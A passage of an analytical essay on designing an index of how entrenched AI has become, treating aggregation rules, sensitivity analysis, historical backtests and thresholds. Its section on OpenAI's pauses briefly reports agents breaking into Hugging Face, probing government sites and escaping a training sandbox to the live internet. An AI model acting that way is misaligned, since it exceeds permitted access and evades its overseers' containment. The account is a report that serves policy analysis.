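*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for three indicators is the cube root of their product. As *p* falls further, the lowest score has more influence and the result approaches that score. Raising *p* above 1 moves the result toward the highest score instead.

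| Rule (equal weights) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| *p* = 2 | 52.9 | 50.3 |
| Maximum | 80 | 60 |

Under the arithmetic mean, one point of commitments always makes up for one point of integration. Under the geometric mean, the rate depends on the scores. In State A, where integration is only 20 and commitments are 80, it would take about four points of commitments to make up for losing one point of integration. The geometric mean is also awkward when one score is zero, because the whole mean is then zero. If State A had no integration and its commitments stayed at 80, its geometric mean would be zero, while its arithmetic mean would be 40.

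According to the handbook, many designers like the geometric mean because it penalises uneven scores and so gives governments a reason to work on whatever they do worst. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, despite very different living conditions, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the low scores by a point increases the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point rise on any indicator increases the second's by only 4%.

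This reasoning suits human development, where a high score is good and people need health as well as income. On an entrenchment index a high score means a halt is difficult, which turns the argument around. Someone who wants a halt needs low barriers everywhere, in the way that a person needs health and income. So it is the ease of a halt that a lopsided profile should reduce. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the ease. State A then has 20, 60 and 80, with a geometric mean of 45.8, and State B has 80, 40 and 40, with a geometric mean of 50.4. Turning these back into entrenchment gives 54.2 for A and 49.6 for B. The ordinary geometric mean put B slightly ahead, and the same formula applied to ease puts A ahead. (The supply-chain index by Pirrone and colleagues multiplies in this second way.)

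Another approach treats indicators as votes and compares two dates or places by counting how many indicators are higher in each. State B beats State A by two votes to one because it is higher on revenue and integration. Munda and Nardo favour voting rules of this kind when weights are supposed to express importance, because an important indicator can be given more votes. But the method ignores the size of the differences, so A's fourfold lead in commitments counts for no more than a lead of one point. Its comparisons can also contradict one another. Suppose the scores for commitments, revenue and integration are 3, 2 and 1 in the first year, 1, 3 and 2 in the second, and 2, 1 and 3 in the third. By majority vote, entrenchment rises in the second year and again in the third, yet it is lower in the third year than in the first.

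The choice of rule often makes little difference. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on their ten invented countries, 13 of the other 16 gave nearly the same ranking as the arithmetic mean, with correlations of 0.88 or more. The three exceptions included both methods that took their weights from the data. The rankings differed mainly for countries with very uneven scores. Similarly, most rules would produce a rising index during a boom in which every AI indicator rises. The results would differ after a crash, when some indicators fall and others don't, and people would by then be arguing about whether a halt had become possible.

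### Which rule fits the definition

The two parts of the definition of entrenchment, cost and political difficulty, require different arithmetic. Costs can be added, so if a halt costs investors $100 billion and customers $50 billion, the total is $150 billion, provided the two figures don't include the same money. A designer who could estimate every loss in dollars would need no goalposts or weights, since each dollar would count once.

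Political difficulty works differently, because opponents can sometimes block a law on their own. A bill to halt AI in the United States would have to pass both houses of Congress, and an industry with enough friends in the Senate could stop it there even if every voter outside the industry were indifferent. On this view, one strong barrier is enough to block change, so the index should take the highest score. The European Union's official statistics use a similar rule, counting people as at risk of poverty or social exclusion if any one of three conditions applies to them. Coal also offers some support, since retiring the plants early would have been fairly cheap and most countries still didn't do it.

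The argument for requiring several barriers at once is that governments can often deal with a single one. If the only serious opponents are a few indebted companies, as in State A, a government can compensate them or take over their leases. It is much harder to buy off the companies, their customers and the customers' employees together. Companies' money may also have little effect on legislators unless voters are worried too. If every barrier had to be high before a halt became impossible, the minimum would be the right rule, and A and B would both score only 20.

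Nobody has tried to halt frontier training, so there is no direct evidence on which view is right. The maximum is the cautious choice for anyone who wants to keep that option open, because it errs towards warning. But it ignores everything except the top score, so a second barrier could double in height without affecting the result. It also depends heavily on the goalposts, because an indicator with a low upper goalpost will usually have the highest score. And if the scores contain errors, the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. The maximum is therefore safest with a small number of scores that share a unit and are shown next to the result.

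Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend a compromise that suits this case well. An ordinary average is defensible within a group of indicators that measure nearly the same thing. To combine groups that can't replace one another, the index should use a rule that limits how much a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

### One defensible index

The specification below follows that layered approach, averaging the indicators within each group and taking the maximum across groups. Each row is a choice that someone with different aims could reasonably make differently.

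| Choice | What the index does | Reason | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which halt | A five-year stop to training in every country with frontier developers; existing models stay in use | It would outlast most chips | A shorter or longer halt |
| Whose costs | Those of the United States | It has the best data | One index per country |
| Unit | Per cent of the US economy | It is the same for every indicator | A separate scale for each |
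| Scale | 0 means none, 100 means 3% of the economy; no cap | 3% is twice the peak of the telecommunications boom | Any other fixed level |
| Building score | Average of AI capex in the past four quarters and contracted payments due in the next four | The two overlap, so they share one weight | Capex alone |
| Dependence score | Average of developers' revenue from outside the AI industry and working time saved by AI | Revenue is probably too low and reported time savings too high | A new survey of firms |
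| Combining the scores | Take the higher one and always print both | One strong barrier may be enough | Publish two scores and no total |
| Politics | List lobbying, bills, strikes and polls without scoring them | Wider use could create opponents or supporters of a halt | Ask a panel for a score |
| Revisions | Recalculate every past value and keep the old versions | Users can tell new methods from real changes | None that keeps the years comparable |

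In symbols, let *k* be AI capex, *c* contracted payments, *r* revenue and *t* time saved. The first three are percentages of GDP, and *t* is a percentage of all working hours. Both *k* and *c* exclude the 0.6% of GDP that the five biggest spenders were already investing in 2022. Then

Building = (100 / 3) × (*k* + *c*) / 2,

Dependence = (100 / 3) × (*r* + *t*) / 2,

Index = the higher of Building and Dependence.

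Because the indicators share a unit, most of the problems with normalisation don't arise. The OECD handbook notes that such indicators may not need normalising, and that normalising them anyway loses information. Raising the 3% figure to 6% would halve every score without changing the comparisons, whereas moving one goalpost can change them in an index with a separate goalpost for each indicator.

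Published figures are enough for a rough first reading. Capex for 2026 should be about 2.4% of GDP, or 1.8% after subtracting 0.6%. There doesn't seem to be a total for all five companies' contracted payments due in the next four quarters, so capex has to stand in for both measures, which gives a building score of 60. The same calculation gives 20 for 2025 and, on Wachter and Wachter's estimate, 93 for 2027.

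The dependence score averages two measures, AI revenue as a share of GDP and the share of working hours saved by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $107 billion, or 0.34% of GDP. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from a survey that AI saved 1.6% of working hours in August 2025. The average is 0.97%, which gives a dependence score of 32. The index is therefore 60, set by the building score, and dependence is about half that. The dependence score is less reliable than the building score because its revenue figure leaves out Google and Microsoft and includes some payments from other AI firms, and its survey figure is more than a year old.

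The most questionable choice is treating 1% of GDP spent on data centres as equal to 1% of working time saved. Neither figure measures the loss from a halt to training, since companies would keep their clusters and workers would keep their existing models. Both scores therefore probably overstate the yearly loss at first, and nobody knows which overstates it more. A designer should publish how the index changes when a per cent of spending counts for half or twice as much as a per cent of time.

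The maximum could be misleading for State B. Under this specification, A scores 80 because of its commitments, and B scores 60 because of its revenue and integration. Yet a halt to training might be fairly easy in B, where investment has already collapsed and users would keep their models. Dependence still belongs in the calculation, because people who do much of their work with AI have the most to gain from a better model, and some would oppose the halt out of fear for their existing tools, even though they would keep them. Anyone who finds those reasons weak can use the building score alone. The dependence score is the relevant one for a halt to the use of AI.

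Each group has two indicators, fewer than the three that the European Commission guide calls the acceptable minimum and the five to seven it calls good practice. Chip sales and data-centre construction are the obvious candidates for a third measure of building, but they would mostly count the same money again. A third measure of dependence would be much more useful, especially a survey of firms' switching costs and of how much they would pay for the next model. The amount they would pay should have its own score.

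## Testing whether the index measures entrenchment

On a first reading, the index gave a building score of 60 and a dependence score of 32. Before anyone acts on these scores, the index should undergo two separate tests. A robustness test checks whether the result holds when the designer makes other reasonable choices. A test of construct validity checks whether a higher score means that a halt would be harder. Passing the robustness test is not evidence of validity. An index made of capex, chip sales and data-centre construction would hardly change under different weights, because all three track the same spending, yet it could rise for years without a halt becoming any harder.

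### Changing the choices at random

The usual robustness test is a Monte Carlo analysis, which recalculates the index thousands of times with randomly chosen settings. In the OECD handbook's procedure, the designer lists every uncertain choice and figure and gives each a probability distribution, which can be as simple as three equally likely options. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each item and calculates the index. The spread of the results shows how much the index depends on the designer's judgement.

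The handbook's example, the Technology Achievement Index, has six uncertain inputs. There are two ways to fill in missing data, three ways to normalise, nine choices of indicators (all eight, or all but one), three aggregation rules, three weighting schemes and 20 experts whose weights could be used. That makes 9,720 combinations, although some of the methods don't work together. Random sampling gives a good estimate of the spread of results without calculating every combination. It also works for inputs that vary continuously, such as the error in a revenue figure.

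The designer can test the entrenchment index by hand because only two choices are disputed. The first is whether to use the higher of the two scores or their average. The second is whether 1 per cent of GDP spent on building should count half as much as 1 per cent of working time, the same, or twice as much.

| | Spending counts half | Spending counts the same | Spending counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
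| Higher score | 32 | 60 | 120 |
| Average | 31 | 46 | 76 |

The index could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 120. Sensitivity analysis, the second half of the procedure, finds out which choice causes most of that spread. For a choice *X* and a result *Y*, the measure is

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

the share of the variance in the results that comes from *X* alone. To calculate it for the value of spending, take the average of each column (31.5, 53 and 98). The variance of those three averages is 768, and the variance of all six results is 945, so *S* is 0.81. For the choice between the higher score and the average it is only 0.10, and the remaining 0.09 comes from the two choices acting together. A designer with limited time should therefore spend it on finding out how much spending should count, not on arguing about maximums and averages.

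The direction of change is much more robust than the level. Spending and revenue both rose between 2025 and 2026, so all six versions of the index would have risen.

### A recent audit

AI indices have begun to publish tests of this kind. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) rank 135 countries on how well they govern AI and report what they call an independent statistical pre-audit. The audit calculated the ranking in 47 ways, varying the normalisation, weighting and aggregation methods, and used a tool adapted from one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most of the variants were fixed and some used random weights, so the audit was smaller than a full Monte Carlo analysis.

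Norway came first throughout the published range, but countries in the middle moved much more. China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. About a third of countries moved by more than ten places even when the audit considered only the linear methods, which are the closest to the index's own.

The published ranges are probably too narrow because they exclude the geometric mean, which changed the ranking more than almost any other choice, and each country's highest and lowest ranks. Adeleke and colleagues explain that their data contain many zeros, which sharply lower a geometric mean, and that they wanted ranges consistent with their own method. But readers need to see the results of the alternatives to judge how much the ranking depends on that method. The designer of an entrenchment index would also be tempted to leave out the rule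 that disrupted the ranking most.

Norway's secure first place shows that it scores well on these indicators however one combines them, but not that AI treats people in Norway better than people elsewhere. The OECD handbook says that robustness doesn't guarantee a sensible index. It advises designers to also work backwards, by asking what concept the available indicators would measure well and whether that concept is useful. Most AI data would measure the size of the industry well.

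The handbook also suggests comparing an index with an outside variable that it ought to predict. It plots the Technology Achievement Index against income per person in OECD countries and finds that the index accounts for 47% of the variation in income. This is weak support for the index, since rich countries can afford more technology. For entrenchment, the obvious outside variable would be the difficulty of actual halts, but no government has halted frontier AI, so a designer has to look for substitutes.

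### Technologies that governments later restricted

One substitute is to score older technologies as they stood before governments restricted them, and check whether those with higher scores were harder to restrict. The table roughly assesses four well-known cases without formally scoring them.

| Technology | Likely score beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | High, because most cars used it | Removal took decades in many countries |
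| CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators | Fairly high | Rich countries ended most production by 1996, 22 years after chemists identified the danger to the ozone layer |
| Asbestos in the United States | Low by 1991, because use had fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak | A court overturned most of a national ban in 1991, and the government banned the last type in use only in 2024 |
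| Nuclear power in Germany | High, because it supplied over a fifth of electricity | The government closed eight of 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and the last three in 2023 |

Leaded petrol and CFCs fit the idea that spending and use make a technology hard to stop, but asbestos and German nuclear power do not. The American ban on asbestos failed largely because the court thought the regulator had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy, which no measure of the industry would have revealed. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already legislated for a phase-out once, so a single accident abroad was enough to make it close almost half its reactors. An index that left out organised opposition would have badly overestimated how hard those reactors were to close.

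*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of such efforts, identifies another missing variable, which is whether the mechanism of harm is newly discovered. The article concludes that this predicts difficulty and delay better than whether the technology is new. Controls came more easily when people already understood how the harm happened, even if the technology was new. The most contentious cases were those in which scientists had just discovered how something familiar could cause harm. CFCs, for example, had seemed harmless until scientists discovered that they destroy ozone. That discovery set off real scientific disagreement, which was hard to separate from the arguments of companies with products to defend.

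Part of the delay over CFCs came from doubt about the danger, which an entrenchment index isn't meant to measure, so the backtest's result depends on the starting year. Counting from 1985, when researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, cuts the delay from 22 years to 11. AI's most serious dangers are also disputed, so a halt could be very hard to agree on even if the entrenchment score is low.

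The article also explains why growth might make control easier. Advocates of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, but as an activity expands, they find it easier to persuade people that its risks deserve attention. Meanwhile, engineers find cheaper ways to reduce the harm. If AI follows this pattern, the political half of entrenchment could fall as the economic half rises.

Three of the four cases in the table are bans on products already in use, and the fourth is the closure of working power stations. A halt to training has closer precedents in scientific research. The article describes how biologists stopped some early experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s while they assessed the risk, and how the United States later froze funding for work that could make dangerous flu viruses more contagious. It attributes the strong control in such cases to public funding and small,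 closely connected groups of researchers. Frontier training also involves few organisations, but they rely on private money, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants.

A proper backtest would fix the scoring rule and the measure of difficulty in advance, and use only figures available at the time. Even then, four cases prove little. There are 24 ways to put four technologies in order, so an index with no validity at all would match the true order of difficulty once in 24 tries. A designer who tried five unrelated versions of the index would have a probability of

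1 − (23/24)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 19%

of finding at least one perfect match. The list also leaves out technologies that nobody managed to restrict, which may have been the most entrenched of all. A better test would include failed attempts and perhaps 30 cases altogether, though gathering comparable figures on spending and use for 30 old technologies would be a big job.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its own frontier training, which is the closest anyone has come to a halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the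 company had since found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It used the pause to tighten security and monitoring.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products. Smaller training runs went ahead, but the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman said new models would still arrive soon and only later releases would be affected. GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September.

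The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the live internet. The company stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

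The two pauses together lasted at most 25 days, or 1.4% of a five-year halt. A delay that will probably end next week gives no one a reason to break a 30-year lease or sell a chip maker's shares. OpenAI also chose what to stop and when, so it could protect the work it valued most, and it didn't have to overcome opposition from governments or other companies. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump, who regards fears about AI as overblown, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That remark may be better evidence about the politics of a halt than either pause.

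A pause by one company could also overstate the cost of a general halt, because rivals can use the time to catch up. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outran its control of them, but it withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Competition may explain this reluctance, and a halt that bound every developer would remove much of that pressure. It is therefore unclear even whether the pauses overstate or understate the cost of a halt.

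OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, which included most or all of both pauses. This fits the expectation that customers would keep paying for existing models during a halt to training. But the launch of Astra and OpenAI's price cuts are enough to explain the growth, and a delay to later models would not affect sales until those models were due.

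The pauses could still help estimate one part of the cost. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that were not training new models might therefore have earned money by serving customers. OpenAI says only that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it published how many chips stood idle and how many it moved to other work, outsiders could estimate what a week without training costs and check that it had paused. Some online commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a company might call a pause a safety measure when a training run was going badly, and the two look much the same from outside.

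### Asking experts

Another substitute is to ask a panel of people who know how governments and industries behave. It might include former regulators, trade negotiators, chip executives, union officials and people who have worked on arms control. The panel should be asked something specific, such as the probability that, if the American president proposed a five-year halt to training next month, Congress would pass it within two years and developers would still be obeying it a year later. If the question were just "How entrenched is AI?", each member would define "entrenched" differently.

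The panel should answer before seeing the index, and repeat the exercise every year. Comparisons are easier to make than probability estimates, so the organisers could also describe pairs of situations and ask in which one a halt would be harder. If the index rose by 20 points in a year when most experts thought a halt had become easier, the designer would need to explain the discrepancy.

Agreement between the experts and the index would be less informative than disagreement, because experts read the same headlines about trillion-dollar commitments that feed the index, so both could be wrong for the same reason. None of the experts has seen a halt to frontier AI either, so nobody knows whose judgement to trust. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a partial remedy: test experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The test questions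 could cover whether a state would pass a data-centre moratorium, or how much a company's commitments would rise by its next filing. Skill at these questions might not carry over to a national halt, but an expert who was regularly wrong about small restrictions would deserve less weight on a large one.

A yearly panel is probably the best value of the three substitutes because it is cheap, concerns AI itself, and can reveal obstacles that nobody has thought to measure. A large backtest would be more objective but much slower, and OpenAI's pauses reflect only one company's experience.

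### Ravallion's objection

In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion, who directed research at the World Bank, criticised composite indices whose designers get little or no guidance from theory or established practice. He doubted that most such indices were worth building. These designers pick from whatever data exist and set the weights freely, and users can't easily tell what the result means. GDP also combines very different things, but it follows an accounting framework and mostly uses market prices as weights.

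Ravallion was particularly concerned about the trade-offs hidden in indices such as the Human Development Index. That index takes the logarithm of income and then the geometric mean of its three parts. With UNDP's current goalposts, if a country has a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 a person, an extra year of life expectancy raises its score as much as an extra $59 of income per person. If life expectancy is 80 and income is $60,000, the extra year is worth about $6,750. The formula therefore values a year of life over a hundred times as much in the richer country, a view few people would state openly.

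In *The HDI 2010* (2011), Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi defended the Human Development Index by arguing that it measures people's capabilities, not their welfare. The trade-offs between its components therefore shouldn't be read as the value of a life. An entrenchment index can't be defended this way, because its weights are claims about what makes AI hard to halt. Giving 1% of GDP in data centres the same weight as 1% of working time implies that both add equally to the difficulty of a halt, which may be false.

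UNDP had offered a more practical reply in 1992, quoted in the OECD handbook, that poor data are a reason to improve the data, not to abandon the index. This has some merit, since the embarrassment of a gap in a published index may persuade someone to pay for a survey. But index designers often adjust the weights to fit the gaps instead. Adeleke and colleagues give the work of civil society groups only 10% of the score, partly because data on it are so uneven, so their ranking partly reflects what was easy to count. They suggest raising the weight once the data improve.

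Ravallion's criticism applies to about half of the proposed entrenchment index. The definition of entrenchment provides some theory, and using a common unit removes most of the freedom to choose scales. But under that theory, the dependence score should measure the value that new models would add. It uses revenue and time saved instead because those figures are available.

### A number, a dashboard or an estimate in dollars

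Ravallion thought that users might often be better off with a dashboard, a set of separate series shown side by side. An AI dashboard could show capex, payments due, revenue, hours saved, lobbying and polls, each in its own unit. A financial supervisor could then see if commitments were falling while use was still growing, just as separate series exposed the Conference Board's false alarm. If the Census Bureau changed its question again, only one series would break.

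But a dashboard leaves readers to weigh the indicators themselves, and they may pick the one that suits their case. Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who design poverty measures, object to dashboards because separate totals hide whether the same people are deprived in several ways at once. The equivalent for AI would be firms that have both dismissed the staff who knew the old process and scrapped the old software. Two national percentages can't show how many firms have done both, and neither can an index calculated from them. Finding out requires a survey of individual firms.

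The third option is to estimate directly what a halt would cost in output, asset values and jobs. Lost output depends mainly on how much new models would have added. Suppose they would raise American GDP by a further *g* every year. Over a five-year halt, the losses add up to

*g* + 2*g* + 3*g* + 4*g* + 5*g* = 15*g*.

If *g* is 0.2% of GDP, the country loses 3% of a year's output, or about $0.9 trillion. If *g* is 1%, it loses 15%, or about $4.7 trillion. A full estimate would also subtract some gains, such as cheaper services from developers that catch up, and add the short-term damage from cancelled construction.

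It would be a mistake to add the fall in asset values to this total. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future, so the two figures partly describe the same loss. If a halt cost a company $10 billion of profit every year from then on, and investors discounted future profits at 8% a year, its shares would lose

$10 billion / 0.08 = $125 billion.

The $125 billion loss overlaps with the yearly $10 billion loss, so adding them would double-count. The $125 billion figure is still worth publishing because it shows how much shareholders could lose on the day of the announcement and whether their lenders might be in trouble. Job losses also overlap with lost output, since output includes wages. But losing a few thousand construction jobs in one county might decide how its representative voted, even though it would barely affect national output.

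The great advantage of a direct estimate is that people can compare it with other things. A legislator can ask whether avoiding a given risk is worth $0.9 trillion, and a treaty negotiator can work out how much compensation to offer. They can't do either with an index score of 60. But a direct estimate takes months of work, depends heavily on guesses about *g*, and leaves out politics.

| | What a decision-maker learns only from this | What it leaves out |
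|---|---|---|
| Single index | Whether entrenchment as a whole has risen, under a rule fixed beforehand | Which part changed, and what a halt would cost |
| Dashboard | Which signals are rising or falling, and which groups they affect | How to weigh signals that disagree |
| Direct estimate | How large the losses would be and who would bear them | Political resistance, and changes between one estimate and the next |

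The single index currently has the weakest case. Its only real advantage is that a fixed rule stops people from emphasising a different data series each quarter, but that helps only if the rule measures entrenchment, and no test has yet shown that it does. Governments would do better to start with a quarterly dashboard and a direct estimate every year or two, published as a range. The expert panel could judge political resistance, which neither the dashboard nor the estimate measures well. If an index calculated alongside them agreed with the panel for several years, including at least one in which AI spending fell, it would deserve more attention.

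## Whether any value could mark a point of no return

No value of the index can mark a point of no return, meaning a date after which a halt that was once feasible no longer is. At best the index measures how much disruption a halt would cause, while a government's decision also depends on how much disruption it will accept, which can change within days. A threshold could still serve a more modest purpose, such as deciding when to review the evidence.

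### Impossible, unaffordable or useless

People use "point of no return" for three different situations, and an index of cost is relevant to only one of them.

A halt becomes impossible when no group of governments could enforce it, however hard they tried. That depends on how many chips a training run needs, where the chips are and who can monitor them. If it takes 100,000 chips today to train a model that beats every existing one, and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year, training the same model would take about 400 chips after five years. Inspectors would then have many more places to search, even if spending on AI had not changed.

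A halt becomes politically unfeasible when governments could still enforce it but the people in power won't accept the consequences. They might fear a recession, a collapse in pension funds or defeat at the next election.

A halt becomes useless once dangerous capabilities have spread. If someone published a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, governments could stop all training the next day, perhaps at little economic cost, but anyone with a copy could still use the model.

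An entrenchment index can help show whether a halt is unaffordable, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a halt is impossible or useless. A halt can become less expensive and harder to enforce at the same time. In a crash, for example, bankrupt data-centre companies might sell their chips cheaply to buyers whom no inspector was tracking. The index would show the lower cost of a halt but not the greater difficulty of enforcing it.

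### Four assumptions behind a threshold

A halt is affordable at time *t* as long as

*C*(*t*) < *W*(*t*),

where *C* is its cost and *W* is the highest cost that those in power are willing to bear. To mark a point of no return on the index, someone has to assume that

- the index tracks *C*
- *W* stays roughly constant
- *C* never falls
- somebody can find out the index value at which *C* overtakes *W*.

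If all four were true, the index would pass the critical value once and stay above it. But no test has yet shown that the index tracks the cost of a halt, and the six versions calculated earlier ranged from 31 to 120. With a threshold of 50, three of the six would indicate that the point of no return has already passed.

The assumption of constant willingness is the weakest. A crude model of willingness is

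*W* = *r* × *L*,

where *L* is the loss from an AI disaster and *r* is how much people in power think a halt would reduce its probability. If they imagine a disaster that costs a full year's GDP and think a halt would make it 2 percentage points less likely, they would give up at most 2% of a year's GDP. If an accident convinces them that the reduction is 20 points, they would give up 20%. The earlier estimates for a five-year halt ran from 3% of a year's GDP to 15%, so the accident would take willingness from below the lowest estimate to above the highest. Capex, revenue and hours of work done with AI might be exactly the same as the week before. (The lockdowns of 2020 suggest that economic size alone does not prevent a shutdown once people are frightened enough.)

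Concern about AI has been high in 2026, even as spending has broken records, and it crosses party lines. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

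People in the industry have also become more willing to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, seven months after the company dropped its conditional promise to pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). OpenAI's two pauses came in the same few months.

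None of this shows that anyone would pay for a five-year halt. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and most people in the same poll also thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy. It would be better to ask whether they would accept a 3% lower income in return for a halt. The company leaders also want something much shorter than five years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and opposes a general pause. Ninety days is about a twentieth of five years. So willingness to pay can rise along with spending, but it may still be far below the cost of a five-year halt.

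Willingness (*W*) also depends on who holds office. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, while 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. A new president with different views could change *W* on inauguration day, even if public opinion and the industry stayed the same.

The cost of a halt can also fall. If investors stopped believing in the next generation of models, the expected yearly gain from new models might fall by four fifths, and the cost of a halt would fall with it. Chip makers would have fewer orders left to lose, shareholders would already have taken most of their losses, and the stock of AI equipment would roughly halve after three years without new spending. A crash might also make governments more cautious about a halt, since few politicians want to close down an industry during a recession, but this caution might not always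 outweigh the drop in cost.

The invented figures below, in per cent of a year's GDP, show how often a halt could become affordable and stop being so.

| Year | What happens | Cost of a halt | Willingness to pay | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A boom begins | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Spending doubles | 4 | 3 | No |
| 3 | AI causes a serious accident | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | Public attention moves on | 6 | 4 | No |
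| 5 | The market crashes | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Someone who declared a point of no return in year 2, when the cost reached 4, would have been proved wrong within a year, even though the cost had gone up.

The critical value would be hard to find even if it were constant. No government has tried a halt, and a failed attempt would show only that a particular halt cost too much at that time. By the earlier formula, a two-year halt costs a fifth as much as a five-year one, so it might still be easily affordable at an index value where a five-year halt was hopeless.

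A defender of thresholds could reply that willingness falls as cost rises. A bigger industry has more money to spend on elections, and people who rely on AI at work may come to see any limit on it as a threat. If so, a permanent crossing would be much more likely than the table suggests. This is plausible, and probably the best argument for taking a political point of no return seriously. But so far the growth of AI has also produced accidents and job fears that make people want limits, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

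Even a reliable finding that a halt is unaffordable today would not establish a point of no return, because the halt would also have to remain unaffordable in every later year. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of an accident, election or crash that makes a halt affordable again. The probability of going ten years without such an event is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%,

and for twenty years it is 12%. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the ten-year figure is 82%. Campaigners shouldn't take too much comfort from this, because a second chance could arrive after dangerous models had spread, when a halt would be affordable and useless. It could also find governments with no idea where the chips were.

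### How other fields set their thresholds

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, built a composite index to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. *Global systemically important banks* (2013) gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. A bank with 3% of the combined size of all the banks in the sample scores 300 for size, and its total score is the average of its five category scores.

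The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the cutoff as a score of 130. A bank that reaches it must hold extra capital to absorb losses, equal to 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. The requirement rises with every further 100 points, to 3.5% at 530.

Regulators chose the cutoff score for designating banks as globally systemically important. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Global Systemically Important Banks* explains that the Basel Committee first ranked 73 banks using 2009 data, looked at how the scores clustered, and designated the top 27. The Committee then added two more on the judgement of their national supervisors. It later fixed the cutoff at 130, using data from the end of 2012. Moving from 129 to 130 does not in itself make a bank dangerous. The Committee calls the indicators approximate and warns against treating them as measures of risk.

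The committee could set a sensible cutoff because it had dozens of banks to compare and had just watched several fail. When one category influenced the scores more than intended, the committee capped it. An entrenchment index for the United States would have only one country and one boom to draw on, and no failed attempts to halt AI. The banks' cutoff also has mild and reversible consequences. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that in 2025 Deutsche Bank moved down a step, while Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up. A bank wrongly placed above the cutoff loses some profit until the next review. A mistaken announcement that AI can no longer be stopped might do far more harm.

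Copying the formula would be a mistake in any case, because it has the same flaw as the Vibrancy Tool's formula. The combined size of the banks in the sample rose by 69% between 2013 and 2024, from €66 trillion to €112 trillion, so a bank that grew by 69% would have had the same size score at both dates.

**Financial crises.** Economists who try to predict banking crises have something closer to a scientific threshold. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann test several signals, including the "credit gap", which is how far a country's total private debt, as a percentage of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. They count a warning as correct if a crisis follows within three years. They choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms relative to correct warnings while catching at least two thirds of crises.

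For the credit gap, that threshold is 9 percentage points. It caught 80% of the 30 crises in their data. The false-alarm rate was 25.7% of the success rate, which makes it

0.257 × 80% ≈ 21%.

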